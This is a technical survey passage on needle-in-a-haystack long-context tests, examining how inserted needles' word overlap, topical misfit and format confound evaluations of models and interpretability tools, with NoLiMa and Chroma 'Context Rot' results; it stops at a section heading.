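# Lexical and semantic salience of inserted needles as a confound in long-context tests

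## How an inserted sentence can stand out, and why that matters for testing tools

A needle-in-a-haystack test measures whether a large language model can find one fact in a very long text. The tester writes a short passage containing the fact (the needle), inserts it into a long text on other subjects (the haystack), and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. Researchers first used these tests to compare models, and now also use them to check interpretability tools, which are methods for finding out what goes on inside a model or which part of its input an answer came from. A tool passes if it points to the needle.

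Inserted passages, or needles, tend to stand out. A needle may repeat the words of the question, be the only sentence about its topic in two hundred pages, or interrupt a paragraph that has nothing to do with it. Salience is any property that lets a reader, a model or a tool locate the needle without working out that it answers the question. A tool can find a salient needle for reasons that have little to do with how the model reached its answer and still score just as well.

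### The 2023 test and its answer key

Most later work copies a version of the test from November 2023. Greg Kamradt, a developer, used Paul Graham's essays about startups as the haystack and inserted a sentence that begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich" and goes on to recommend doing so in Dolores Park when the weather is sunny. The listing for his code on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is titled *Needle In A Haystack* and describes the procedure. The tester puts the needle at a chosen depth in a context of a chosen length, asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this over a grid of depths and lengths. Kamradt ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 8 November and on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on 21 November.

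Sources differ on the wording of the question. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the default as "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?", and *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) uses the same wording. Anthropic's December 2023 post *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* has "the most fun thing" instead. The choice changes how many words the question shares with the needle and whether the needle, read strictly, answers the question.

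Inserted needles are useful to people who build interpretability tools because the tester knows exactly where the evidence span is. The evidence span is the part of the text that the correct answer depends on. In an ordinary document, somebody has to read the text and mark the span, and even a careful annotator can miss a second sentence that states the same fact. A tester who inserts the needle knows the span down to the token (the word or piece of a word that a model processes as one unit) and can generate thousands of cases with little effort. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) formalizes this method. It starts with passages p₁ … pₙ that are irrelevant to both the question q and the answer k. Inserting k gives a new context x′ = p₁ … k … pₙ, and the set 𝓘ₖ holds the positions of the inserted tokens. Testers can then grade a tool by how much of its score falls inside 𝓘ₖ. The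 retrieval-head score, which ranks parts of a model by how much they copy from the needle, uses the same set.

### Three relations that descriptions of the test run together

That notation uses one letter for both the needle and the answer, and informal descriptions often conflate more than these two. It helps to distinguish how the question relates to the needle, how the needle relates to the answer, and how the needle relates to the haystack, because a test can be trivial in one of these respects and hard in another.

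A needle can share words with its question, or share its topic while using different words. Either cue helps only a reader who has seen the question. Someone who hadn't seen it would have no reason to search the essays for "San Francisco", but someone who had could find the needle with a word search.

Where the answer sits relative to the words that match the question affects what the model must do after finding them. An and colleagues point out that in Kamradt's needle the answer comes directly after the words of the question, a pattern they call forward retrieval, so the model only has to find the repeated phrase and keep copying. They built other tasks that vary this. In one, the model gets the ID of a database entry and must return the label and description that follow it. In another, it gets a line of code and must return the name of the function containing it, which comes earlier in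 the text. Both queries repeat a string from the context exactly, yet GPT-4-Turbo scored 89.6% on the forward database task and 66.1% on the backward code task. The two tasks also differ in the kind of text and in how strictly answers are scored, so direction may account for only part of that gap.

A needle can also make its answer more likely simply by being in the context, whatever the question is. *Memory as a cache* (2026) calls this presence bias and measures it with needles made of an eight-token key followed by a one-token value. At the end of the context, the tester repeats either the matching key or a different one. To isolate the effect of the match, the tester subtracts the value's log-probability under the wrong key from its log-probability under the matching key. The needle's presence alone shifted the value's log-probability by 0.25 on average at the length used in training,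 and by as much as 1.0 in individual conditions. A tester who only compared the answer's probability with and without the needle would count that shift as retrieval.

A needle's fit is how well it matches the surrounding text in topic, style and flow. A model can detect poor fit without knowing the question, and the most familiar cue is a mismatch in topic. On the day Anthropic released its Claude 3 models, VentureBeat reported an internal test in which the needle was about pizza toppings and the haystack was about programming languages, startups and finding work one loves. Claude 3 Opus quoted the right sentence, then added that it seemed out of place and might have been inserted as a joke or to test whether the model was paying attention. Whether or not this amounts to awareness of testing, which VentureBeat doubted, the output shows that the model could detect the mismatch.

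An inserted sentence can also stand out by interrupting the flow of the text. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, the documentation of a public implementation of the test, describes runs on two Mistral models with a needle about the first band to perform on the Moon. Some replies named the correct band and then called the sentence a non-sequitur or unrelated to the rest of the text. These comments were more common when the needle was at the very end of the context.

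Testers sometimes make a needle's format stand out while fixing a different problem. Kamradt's needle may appear in the training data of models released after 2023, which would let them answer from memory. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) avoids this with the needle "The magic word is [UUID]", where the placeholder stands for a freshly generated random code that no model can have memorised. But a long string of random digits and letters is very conspicuous in the middle of prose, and a detector could find it by looking for unusual characters.

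Poor fit does not always make a needle easier to retrieve. Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1, when asked the San Francisco question, often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer. Anthropic attributed this to training that discouraged unsupported claims, which made the model less likely to rely on a sentence that looked out of place. For comparison, its researchers asked about a sentence Graham had written, on what he did a few hours before Yahoo's acquisition of his company was announced. Claude answered correctly wherever the essay appeared in the context. When the researchers began the model's reply with a phrase introducing the most relevant sentence, the score on the San Francisco needle rose from 27% to 98%.

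That comparison changes two things at once, because the Yahoo question matches Graham's sentence exactly, while the "most fun" question does not quite match a needle about the "best" thing. Anthropic's reading is more plausible given its second example, in which the model noticed an invented holiday inserted into a spending bill but was reluctant to call it real. This implies that a model can find a needle and still decline to use it, which complicates checking a tool.

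### Measuring overlap and fit

The simplest measure of shared wording is ROUGE-1 precision. ROUGE is a family of scores for comparing two texts by the words they have in common, and Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, apply it to the question and the needle:

ROUGE-1 precision = (words of the question that also occur in the needle) ÷ (words in the question)

The question "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" has ten words, and all except "what" occur in the needle, so the score is 9/10, or 0.90. NoLiMa, by contrast, is a benchmark whose questions and needles share as few words as possible. One of its questions is "Which character has been to Dresden?" and the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The needle contains only "to" from the question's six words, so the score is 1/6, or 0.17. To answer, the model has to know that the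 opera house is in Dresden.

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of adjacent words, so it responds to repeated phrases. The table also includes Anthropic's wording of Kamradt's question and a question about writing advice from *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications. In Chroma's needle for that question, "the best writing tip I received from my college classmate" was to write every week.

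| Question | Words shared with its needle | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the best thing to do in San Francisco? | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate? | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco? | 8 of 11 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Which character has been to Dresden? | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0 |

For the tests as a whole, Modarressi and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 precision of 0.905 for Kamradt's and 0.069 for theirs.

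The measure is crude in two ways. It gives "to" the same weight as "Dresden", although "to" occurs throughout any English haystack and so doesn't help locate the needle. It also rises with the length of the text the question is compared with. Modarressi and colleagues report 0.966 for one benchmark of questions about long documents, which is higher than the figure for Kamradt's needle, but they compared the question with the full document. Because a whole book will contain nearly every word of nearly any question, that figure cannot show that the evidence span repeats the question's wording.

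Shared meaning needs a different instrument. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Embedding models disagree with one another, so Chroma averaged the similarity of question and needle over five of them. Its eight needles for the Graham essays ranged from 0.445 to 0.775, and its eight for a haystack of scientific papers from 0.521 to 0.829. This treats similarity to the question as a matter of degree, where a word count tends to sort needles into "literal" and "non-literal".

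To measure how well a needle fit its haystack, Chroma split the haystack into chunks, embedded them, and averaged the needle's cosine similarity to the five closest chunks, again over five embedding models. Needles about writing advice scored 0.529 in the Graham essays, where writing advice is a common theme, and 0.394 in the scientific papers. Needles about ranking search results scored 0.368 in the essays and 0.654 in the papers.

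The writing-advice needle shows that a sentence can suit its haystack even when it shares most of the question's words, in this case three quarters of them. However, the similarity figure measures how close the needle is to the most similar chunks anywhere in the haystack, so a sentence on a theme found elsewhere in the haystack scores well even if it interrupts an unrelated argument.

### The tools and the terms for testing them

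Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built around attention. At each token, a component called an attention head compares the current token with every earlier one and assigns each a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1. The head then combines information from the earlier tokens in those proportions and passes it on. Because the weights are easy to read and plot, they seem to show which tokens the model used. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers have argued since 2019 over whether the weights suffice as an explanation.

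Some attention heads specialise in repetition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that, given a sequence of the form [A][B] … [A], finds the earlier A, attends to the B that came after it, and makes B more likely as the next token. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) identifies such heads by feeding a model a string of random tokens twice over and measuring how strongly each head attends, during the second copy, to the token that followed the same item in the first. It counts a head as an induction head if its average score is above 0.3.

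Repeated wording is easy for a transformer to follow. When a question ends in "San Francisco" and the context contains "San Francisco is eat a sandwich", an induction head can match the repeated name and copy what follows it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) also found heads that copy the meaning of whole words, which models use for tasks such as translation. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim. A copying mechanism could therefore still help a model retrieve a needle that matches the question only in meaning.

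Michalak and Abreu used ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see what changes, to study how RecurrentGemma-2B retrieves needles. This small model combines attention with another kind of layer. Unmodified, it scored 50.3% on Kamradt's test. When they set the attention weights on the needle's tokens to zero while the model wrote its answer, the score fell to 3.7%. When they kept those weights and zeroed all the others, it rose to 85.7%. So the answer depends on the needle. But because the experimenters supplied the needle's position, the experiment doesn't show how the attention heads find it unaided. Matching words could have been an easy way, since nine of the question's ten words appear in the needle.

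A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. Researchers might train one to predict from the activations at a sentence whether the answer depends on that sentence. High accuracy shows that something in the activations distinguishes the sentences the answer depends on from the others. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. When the relevant sentence is an inserted needle, a probe would work just as well on activations that encode only that the sentence does not belong in the surrounding text.

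Attribution tools score each part of the context by its contribution to the output. Some delete a sentence and measure how far the probability of the answer drops. Others use gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change in the input, or take the scores from attention weights.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of performance for both probes and attribution tools. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a long haystack, a tool can score close to 1 without ranking the needle first. For example, in a context of 1,000 sentences with one needle, a tool that ranks the needle third has placed it above 997 of the 999 others and scores 0.998, although its top two choices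 are wrong.

### The confound

In an idealised needle test that the model passes by reading the needle, the needle is the only sentence the model used to produce its answer and also the only salient sentence. A tool that scores sentences purely by whether the model used them would therefore give every sentence the same score as a tool that scores them purely by salience. The two tools would have the same AUROC, and the same value of any other measure computed from those scores and the needle's position. Testing more needles of this kind, at any depth and in haystacks of any length, would not separate them. Only cases in which use and salience differ can do so, such as an inconspicuous sentence that the model used or a conspicuous one that it ignored.

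In actual tests, the tie will usually be approximate, because salience comes in degrees and a haystack of essays contains odd sentences of its own.

The confound can affect either the model or the tool being tested. The model may find the needle because it repeats words from the question. A tool that reports this is correct, but its success gives little assurance that it will work on documents where the evidence and the question use different words. Alternatively, the tool may respond to the oddness of the sentence, regardless of what the model does with it. It would then still point to the needle in cases like Claude 2.1's refusals, where the inserted sentence was in the context but the answer did not rest on it.

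Checking the tool against ablation instead of the needle's position leaves the same problem. Ablation can show that the model used the needle, but a detector of odd sentences will also match that result.

A text-only baseline is a detector that takes only the text as input, not the model's internals. One such baseline could count how many of the question's words appear in each sentence of the essays and pick the sentence with the most. Kamradt's needle contains nine of the question's ten words, so another sentence is very unlikely to score higher. A tool that finds this needle has therefore had a trivial success, meaning a correct result on a test that a text-only baseline would also pass. This does not count against the tool, since a perfect one would find the needle too. But the result cannot show that the tool's scores depend on what happened inside the model, which is the claim that distinguishes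 an interpretability tool from a word search.

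## Experiments that remove the words shared by question and needle

If models find needles by matching words, their scores should drop when the question is reworded to share no words with the needle. NoLiMa, the benchmark with the Dresden question, tests this. Before NoLiMa, in 2024, An and colleagues had pointed out that several open models had near-perfect scores on Kamradt's test, and argued that these scores might overstate how well the models could use a long context. One reason they gave was that forward retrieval suits induction heads, so language models learn it easily.

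Their own tasks support part of this argument. LongAlign-7B and InternLM2-chat-7B come from two model families with near-perfect needle scores, yet they scored only 39.3% and 50.2% on the backward code task, where the answer comes before the repeated string. They also scored only 55.0% and 61.2% on the database task, but direction can't explain those results, because there the answer follows a repeated ID, as an induction head would need. A likelier reason is that all the database entries have the same format, so the target differs from its neighbours mainly in its ID, whereas Kamradt's needle also stands out by topic, as a sentence about sandwiches in a collection of essays about startups. Training matters too. FILM-7B, which An and colleagues trained on questions about short passages at random positions in long contexts, scored 89.0% on the forward task and 83.3% on the backward one, a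 much smaller gap than GPT-4-Turbo's.

In all of these tasks the question still repeats a string from the context. NoLiMa takes the repetition away.

### How NoLiMa works

Each NoLiMa needle names a character and states one fact about them. The question asks which character fits a description that follows from that fact. Modarressi and colleagues wrote five groups of needles. In three, the fact concerns a place (the character lives in a city, lives next to a landmark, or has seen a particular painting up close), and in the other two it concerns a diet.

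A one-hop question, such as the one about Dresden, requires one link between its words and those of the needle. A two-hop question requires a second link. To answer who has been to the state of Saxony, for example, the model must also know that Dresden is in Saxony.

Each group has two word orders. The default order puts the character's name before the keyword (Yuki, then the opera house), and the inverted order puts it after. With several keywords per group, there are 58 question-needle pairs. The researchers placed each needle at 26 evenly spaced positions in each of five haystacks, which gives 58 × 26 × 5 = 7,540 tests per context length. A reply counts as correct if it contains the character's name.

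They made the haystacks by joining random snippets of under 250 tokens from ten open-licence books, so that a model could not rely on having memorised a book. They also excluded character names that already occurred in the haystacks, and filtered out passages that might distract the model or supply a second answer.

Other synthetic tests fall between Kamradt's ROUGE-1 precision of 0.905 and NoLiMa's 0.069. The single-needle task in RULER, a widely used set of long-context tasks, scores 0.571, and BABILong, which hides short chains of facts in books, scores 0.553. RULER's score, though lower than Kamradt's, does not rule out literal matching. Its ROUGE-2 score is 0.461, so most of the words its questions share with the needle come in unbroken phrases, which an induction head can follow. For questions over several documents, Modarressi and colleagues report 0.809 for RULER and 0.689 for HELMET.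 These figures are high partly because each question is compared with the whole relevant document, which is longer than a needle.

A low score on NoLiMa could simply mean that a model has never heard of the Semper Opera House. To allow for this, the researchers measured a base score in short contexts:

base score = average over the 58 pairs of max(s₂₅₀, s₅₀₀, s₁₀₀₀)

Here s₂₅₀ is the model's accuracy on a pair in 250-token contexts, averaged over the five haystacks, and the other two terms are the same average for 500 and 1,000 tokens. A model's effective length is the longest tested context at which its accuracy stays above 85% of its base score.

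Using each pair's best score across three lengths inflates the base scores of weaker models. GPT-4o mini has a base score of 84.8% but scores only 67.7% at 1,000 tokens, so a good part of its measured decline occurs before the context is long by ordinary standards.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models in the main experiment scored less than half their base score. The exceptions were GPT-4o and, narrowly, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Modarressi and colleagues later added newer models, and the table includes three of them: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash (with reasoning off) and Llama 4 Maverick.

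| Model | Claimed context length | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1M | 97.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 16,000 |
| GPT-4o | 128K | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 8,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1M | 94.4% | 68.2% | 48.4% | 2,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2M | 92.6% | 63.9% | 48.2% | 2,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 128K | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% | 2,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200K | 87.5% | 61.7% | 29.8% | 4,000 |
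| Llama 4 Maverick | 1M | 90.1% | 49.0% | 24.5% | 2,000 |

All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. In *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) found that even with extended thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell similarly, from 94.7% at 250 tokens to 45.6% at 32,000. Published scores for 2026 models are scarce. The model introduced in *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026), which uses more efficient forms of attention, has a self-reported score of 54.5% and is the only entry on LLM Stats' *NoLiMa 32K* leaderboard.

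The best recent evidence comes from Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They put four of NoLiMa's diet needles in haystacks of up to a million characters (roughly 260,000 tokens) and asked models to cite the lines they based their answers on. In one version they added a second sentence giving the fact that a two-hop question leaves out. For the question of who cannot eat Brandade, the first needle describes a character as vegan and the second describes Brandade as a dish made with salted cod. Gemini 3 Flash cited the first needle in 99.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 95.1% and GPT-4o in 71.3%. Some newer models did much worse, with GPT-OSS-120B at 26.1% and a small Nemotron model at 11.8%.

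So at least two recent models can find a needle that shares almost no words with the question, in contexts far longer than those in which most models failed in early 2025. It is uncertain how far this carries over to the rest of NoLiMa. Four needles are a small sample, and the second sentence repeats the word "Brandade" from the question and then mentions fish, which gives the model an intermediate step between the question and the vegan. NoLiMa's needles have also been public since February 2025, so recent models may have seen them in training.

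### Putting the shared words back

A lower score on a new benchmark doesn't by itself show that removing the shared words caused the drop. To test this, Modarressi and colleagues restored a literal match in two ways and tested Llama 3.3 70B again. In the direct version, the question uses the needle's own keyword, asking about the Semper Opera House instead of Dresden. The multiple-choice version keeps the original question and adds four names as options, one from the needle and three from the haystack.

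| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| One-hop | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| One-hop, multiple choice | 98.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Two-hop | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Two-hop, multiple choice | 96.3% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

Scores on the direct questions resemble those on Kamradt's test, with no decline between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The model can therefore read a sentence in the middle of a long text, so NoLiMa's difficulty at these lengths must have another cause.

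Pal and colleagues tried a weaker cue, labelling passages throughout the haystack with categories based on the needles' keywords and defining those categories in the prompt. The cue is weaker because a category label can apply to many passages, while the name in a multiple-choice question points directly to the needle. The definitions alone raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at 32,000 tokens from 45.6% to 49.9%, and adding the labels raised it to 52.4%. This small gain is about what one would expect if the difficulty is picking out one sentence among many.

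### Giving the shared word to another sentence

Modarressi and colleagues also kept the question and needle unchanged and inserted a distractor containing the question's keyword, such as a sentence saying there was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper. They placed it between the 20% and 80% marks of the context, at least a fifth of the context's length from the needle.

With the distractor added, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000, and Llama 3.3 70B did even worse. Base scores also fell, from 99.3% to 93.8% for GPT-4o and from 97.3% to 84.4% for Llama, so the distractor did some harm even in short contexts.

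This is in some ways better evidence than the removal of shared words, because the question and needle, and therefore the reasoning they require, are the same with and without the distractor. The newspaper sentence names no character, so it cannot supply a plausible wrong answer. It most likely does harm by drawing attention away from the needle. To be sure that the keyword is responsible, a tester would need to show that the same sentence about an unrelated city does less harm. In a related comparison on NoLiMa, *UNREAL* (2026) reports that passages a retrieval system had selected for the question lowered scores more than the same number of random passages, and that the gap grew with the number of passages. The selected passages may resemble the question in meaning as well as in wording.

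The newspaper sentence shares only "Dresden" with the question and Yuki's needle shares only "to", so counting shared words would not separate them. A baseline that gave rare words more weight would choose the newspaper sentence, which is the distractor. A tool tested on these contexts therefore cannot succeed by following the rarest shared word, although it could on Kamradt's.

### Missing words or an extra step?

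When Modarressi and colleagues replaced "Semper Opera House" with "Dresden" in the question, they removed the wording it shared with the needle, but they also required the model to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Chroma objects to NoLiMa on these grounds. It counts 42 of the 58 question-needle pairs (72.4%) as requiring outside knowledge, so most of the benchmark tests two abilities at once. The drop from 98.5% on direct questions to 56.2% on one-hop questions could come from either change.

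The base score partly answers the objection. Llama 3.3 70B gets 97.7% on one-hop questions in short contexts, so the model can recall and apply the facts. But a step that is easy in a short context may become harder in a long one. Banerjee and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy falls with context length even when retrieval is perfect. NoLiMa's results are consistent with this. Its one-hop and two-hop needles both share almost no words with their questions, yet at 32,000 tokens Llama scores 56.2% with one-hop needles and 25.9% with two-hop needles. Removing shared words cannot account for that 30-point difference. If a second hop lowers accuracy this much in a long context, the first may lower it too.

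Other evidence suggests that extra reasoning alone does not cause a collapse. In a separate test by Banerjee and colleagues, the model has to combine two facts, for example that a company launched a smart wearable called FitBand and that the same company is based in Mumbai. The question asks which smart wearable a company based in Mumbai launched. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length up to a million characters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% up to 700,000. The two facts together contain seven of the question's eleven words. On the NoLiMa needles, where the first needle shares none of the question's content words, Sonnet 4.5 cited that needle in only 64.6% of cases. The two tests use different haystacks, and combining two stated facts differs from recalling an unstated one. Still, the results are roughly what we would expect if losing word overlap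 hurts performance independently of the added reasoning.

Letting the model write out its reasoning helps only a little, which suggests that the extra step is not the whole problem. At 32,000 tokens, it raised Llama's one-hop score from 56.2% to 60.6% and its two-hop score from 25.9% to 34.3%. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from a base score of 99.9% to 31.1% at the same length. But Modarressi and colleagues allowed Llama only three sentences of reasoning and capped the reasoning models at 1,536 tokens, including the answer. A model allowed more tokens might first list the landmarks of Dresden and then look for them in the context, which would recreate the literal match, between the needle and the model's own words.

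Some failures occur even though the model has the knowledge it needs. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) presents a method that uses the question to adjust how a model encodes token positions. The method raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. Adjusting the position encoding cannot teach a model new facts, such as where an opera house is, so in the cases the method recovered, the model must already have had the knowledge and failed to connect it with the needle.

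The multiple-choice condition is the strongest reply to Chroma, because the model still has to make the link between Dresden and the opera house. But having four options makes guessing easier. If Llama knew the answer to 56.2% of the one-hop questions, as before, and picked a name at random for the rest, it would score 67.2% (0.562 + 0.438 × 0.25). It actually scored 93.1%. For two-hop questions, the same calculation gives 44.4%, and the actual score was 87.2%. Guessing would explain about 30% of the improvement in each case.

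The rest is harder to divide up because the four listed names have two effects. They give the model a string to match, and they reduce an open search to four checks, since the model can look up each name and see what the text says about that person. A question that repeated a neutral word from the needle would restore a match without giving the model a shortlist. Similarly, a needle that only paraphrased its question would remove the shared words without requiring any knowledge of geography.

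On this evidence, a literal match with the question is enough to make a needle easy to find, and a match elsewhere in the text clearly hurts performance. It is still unknown how much of the NoLiMa drop comes from the loss of shared words alone. The first finding matters more for testing tools. A model that can use a literal match probably will, so a tool tested only on needles with such matches is untested on needles without them.

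### Where the answer sits when nothing matches

Both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did worse on NoLiMa's inverted needles than on its other needles. Under An and colleagues' argument about forward retrieval, we would expect the inverted needles to be easier, because the name follows the keyword.

Modarressi and colleagues attribute this to the direction in which transformers process text. The activations at a token can hold information only about that token and the text before it. In the default order, "Yuki" comes before "Semper Opera House", so the activations at the opera house can include the name, and a question about Dresden that leads the model to the opera house also leads it to Yuki. In the inverted order, the name comes after the opera house, so the activations there cannot include it. The model has to rely on the information about the opera house stored at the name, which the researchers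 suggest is weaker and more easily lost in long contexts. They did not test this explanation on the models' internals.

The two accounts are compatible, because an induction head depends on a repeated string and NoLiMa doesn't provide one. A literal match also helps when the answer comes before it. In about half of NoLiMa's needles, the name, which is the answer, comes first. If the direct questions used both orders, as the rest of the benchmark does, Llama's 98.5% accuracy means it got at least about 97% right on those needles.

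If the explanation is correct, then in the default order the model may pick up Yuki's name from the activations at the tokens for "Semper Opera House". An attribution tool that scores single tokens could then be accurate if it highlighted "Semper Opera House" and not "Yuki", but a tester who counted only the answer's tokens would mark it wrong.

### What still makes a NoLiMa needle stand out

Removing shared words deals with only one kind of salience. The questions all ask for a character, and the needle still contains that character's name. Because Modarressi and colleagues excluded names that occurred in the haystacks, the correct name appears only in the needle. A detector that listed the names occurring only once would have much less text to search.

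The wording of the needles is also repetitive. All 7,540 tests at each length use one of ten sentence patterns, which come from five groups in two orders. Each pattern has a fixed form, such as a message coming in from someone or a person waiting in line for hours in 2013, and each needle ends with a line break. A probe trained on some NoLiMa needles and tested on others would risk learning these patterns. A classifier given only the text, without the question, could learn them just as well.

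Poor fit is probably a weaker cue here than in Kamradt's test. A haystack of snippets under 250 tokens changes subject more than 120 times in 32,000 tokens, so a detector of abrupt changes would produce many false positives. The needle could still stand out because its subject lasts no more than a sentence, while most snippets stay on theirs for longer.

The filtering has the opposite effect. It removes sentences with words close in meaning to the question's keywords, so few of the remaining sentences share the needle's topic. A search by meaning may then succeed where a word search fails. Banerjee and colleagues tried such a search on their NoLiMa haystacks. They embedded every line, ranked the lines by cosine similarity to the question, and measured how far down the ranking they had to go to include the evidence. For one-hop questions, such as who cannot eat fish-based meals, they needed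 fairly little text. For two-hop questions, such as the one about Brandade, they needed 1,900 characters of a 10,000-character haystack and more than 202,000 characters of a million-character one, about a fifth of the text in both cases.

An embedding search is a text-only baseline that does well on the one-hop diet needles. An attribution tool's success on those needles may therefore be trivial, even though a word search could not find them. The two-hop needles are a harder test, but a baseline that ranks the needle in the top fifth of the haystack would already have an AUROC of roughly 0.8.

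## Experiments that add competing sentences or change the surroundings

A NoLiMa needle shares almost no words with its question, but it may still be the only sentence on its topic. A tester can counter this by adding other sentences on the same topic, or by choosing a haystack where the topic is common. Chroma tried both in its *Context Rot* study of July 2025. It also varied how closely the needle resembled the question and the order of the haystack's sentences.

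The study covers 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, none newer than mid-2025. For each combination of needle, haystack topic and sentence order, Chroma ran each model at eight context lengths and 11 needle positions, for a total of 88 tests. Chroma left models out of some experiments because their context windows were too short. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The researchers labelled about 500 answers by hand and revised GPT-4.1's instructions until it agreed with more than 99% of their labels. That figure is probably slightly too high, because they tuned the instructions on the same answers.

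Chroma has a commercial interest in finding that models become unreliable in long contexts, because it sells software that retrieves short passages so that a model need not read everything. Two of the study's three authors cofounded the company. But the code, needles and distractors are public, so anyone can rerun the experiments.

### Needles that resemble the question less

Chroma wrote one question for each of its two haystacks. The question for Graham's essays was the one about writing advice from a college classmate. The question for the scientific papers was which low-latency reranker (a model that reorders search results) is preferred for scientific domains. The researchers retrieved the ten passages closest to each question and read them to check that the haystack did not already contain an answer. They then wrote eight needles per question, all on a common theme of the haystack but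 varying in similarity to the question.

In short contexts, the models did well even on the needles least similar to the question. As the contexts grew, scores fell for all needles, but faster for the less similar half. Chroma used the same pairs of question and needle at every length, so it attributes the decline to the added text rather than to the difficulty of the pairs. The needle's position made no notable difference.

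This partly answers Chroma's own objection to NoLiMa, since finding a sentence about writing advice does not require knowing where an opera house is. But Chroma also describes its similarity scores as measuring how ambiguous the needles are. A needle that resembles the question less may answer it less clearly, and a model might accept a loosely worded answer among fifty sentences but miss or reject it among ten thousand. The result therefore supports the claim that resemblance to the question helps a model find a needle in a long text, but we cannot tell from it how much of the help comes from shared words, shared meaning or the clarity of the answer.

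The similarity score is itself a text-only baseline, and whether it would find these needles depends on how each needle ranks against the other sentences in the haystack. Even the essay needle least similar to the question, which scored 0.445, would rank first if every other sentence scored lower. That is less likely in a haystack with many other sentences on the same theme, which is a good reason to choose one. Chroma retrieved the passages closest to the question to rule out other answers, and the same step would show a tester where the needle ranks.

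### Sentences that almost answer the question

For its second experiment, Chroma took the needle second most similar to the question from each set of eight, one that the models usually found, and wrote four distractors for it. The table compares the needle about writing advice with its distractors. The last column shows how many of the question's twelve words each sentence contains.

| Sentence | How it begins | Advice | Why it does not answer the question | Shared words |
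|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | "I think the best writing tip I received from my college classmate" | write every week | (it does) | 9 |
| Distractor | "The best writing tip I received from my college professor" | write every day | the advice came from a professor | 8 |
| Distractor | "The worst writing advice I got from my college classmate" | write each essay in five styles | it was the worst advice | 10 |
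| Distractor | "The best writing advice I got from my classmate" | write each essay in three styles | this was in high school | 10 |
| Distractor | "I thought the best writing advice I got from my college classmate" | write each essay in four styles | the writer no longer thinks so | 11 |

Apart from the opening "I think" and the advice itself, the first distractor differs from the needle by one word, with "professor" in place of "classmate". The last distractor is a wrong answer only because it ends with "but not anymore".

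Three of the four distractors share more words with the question than the needle does. Choosing the sentence with the most shared words finds Kamradt's needle, but here it would pick the last distractor. Counting pairs of adjacent words would favor that distractor even more, since its ROUGE-2 score is 0.82 and the needle's is 0.45.

A single distractor lowered accuracy and all four together lowered it further, with larger effects in longer contexts. When Chroma put the writing-advice sentences in the haystack of scientific papers, distractor 3 lowered accuracy the most, and distractors 2 and 3 appeared most often in wrong answers. If the numbers start at one and follow the order in which Chroma lists the sentences, these are the "worst" advice and the high-school advice. In that case, the distractor with the most shared words was not the most harmful, so something other than word overlap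 must have contributed. This ranking is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one set of sentences and each model had only 11 needle positions per length, so one extra error changes a model's score by nine points.

Unlike NoLiMa's newspaper sentence about Dresden, these distractors offer a plausible wrong answer. Claude models gave the fewest wrong answers of this kind. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in particular tended to abstain when uncertain, replying that no answer could be found, as they also did in Chroma's separate test on long chat histories. GPT models had the highest rate of confident wrong answers. The accuracy score counts both abstentions and wrong answers as failures, but they are very different for someone testing an attribution tool.

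### Many needles from one template

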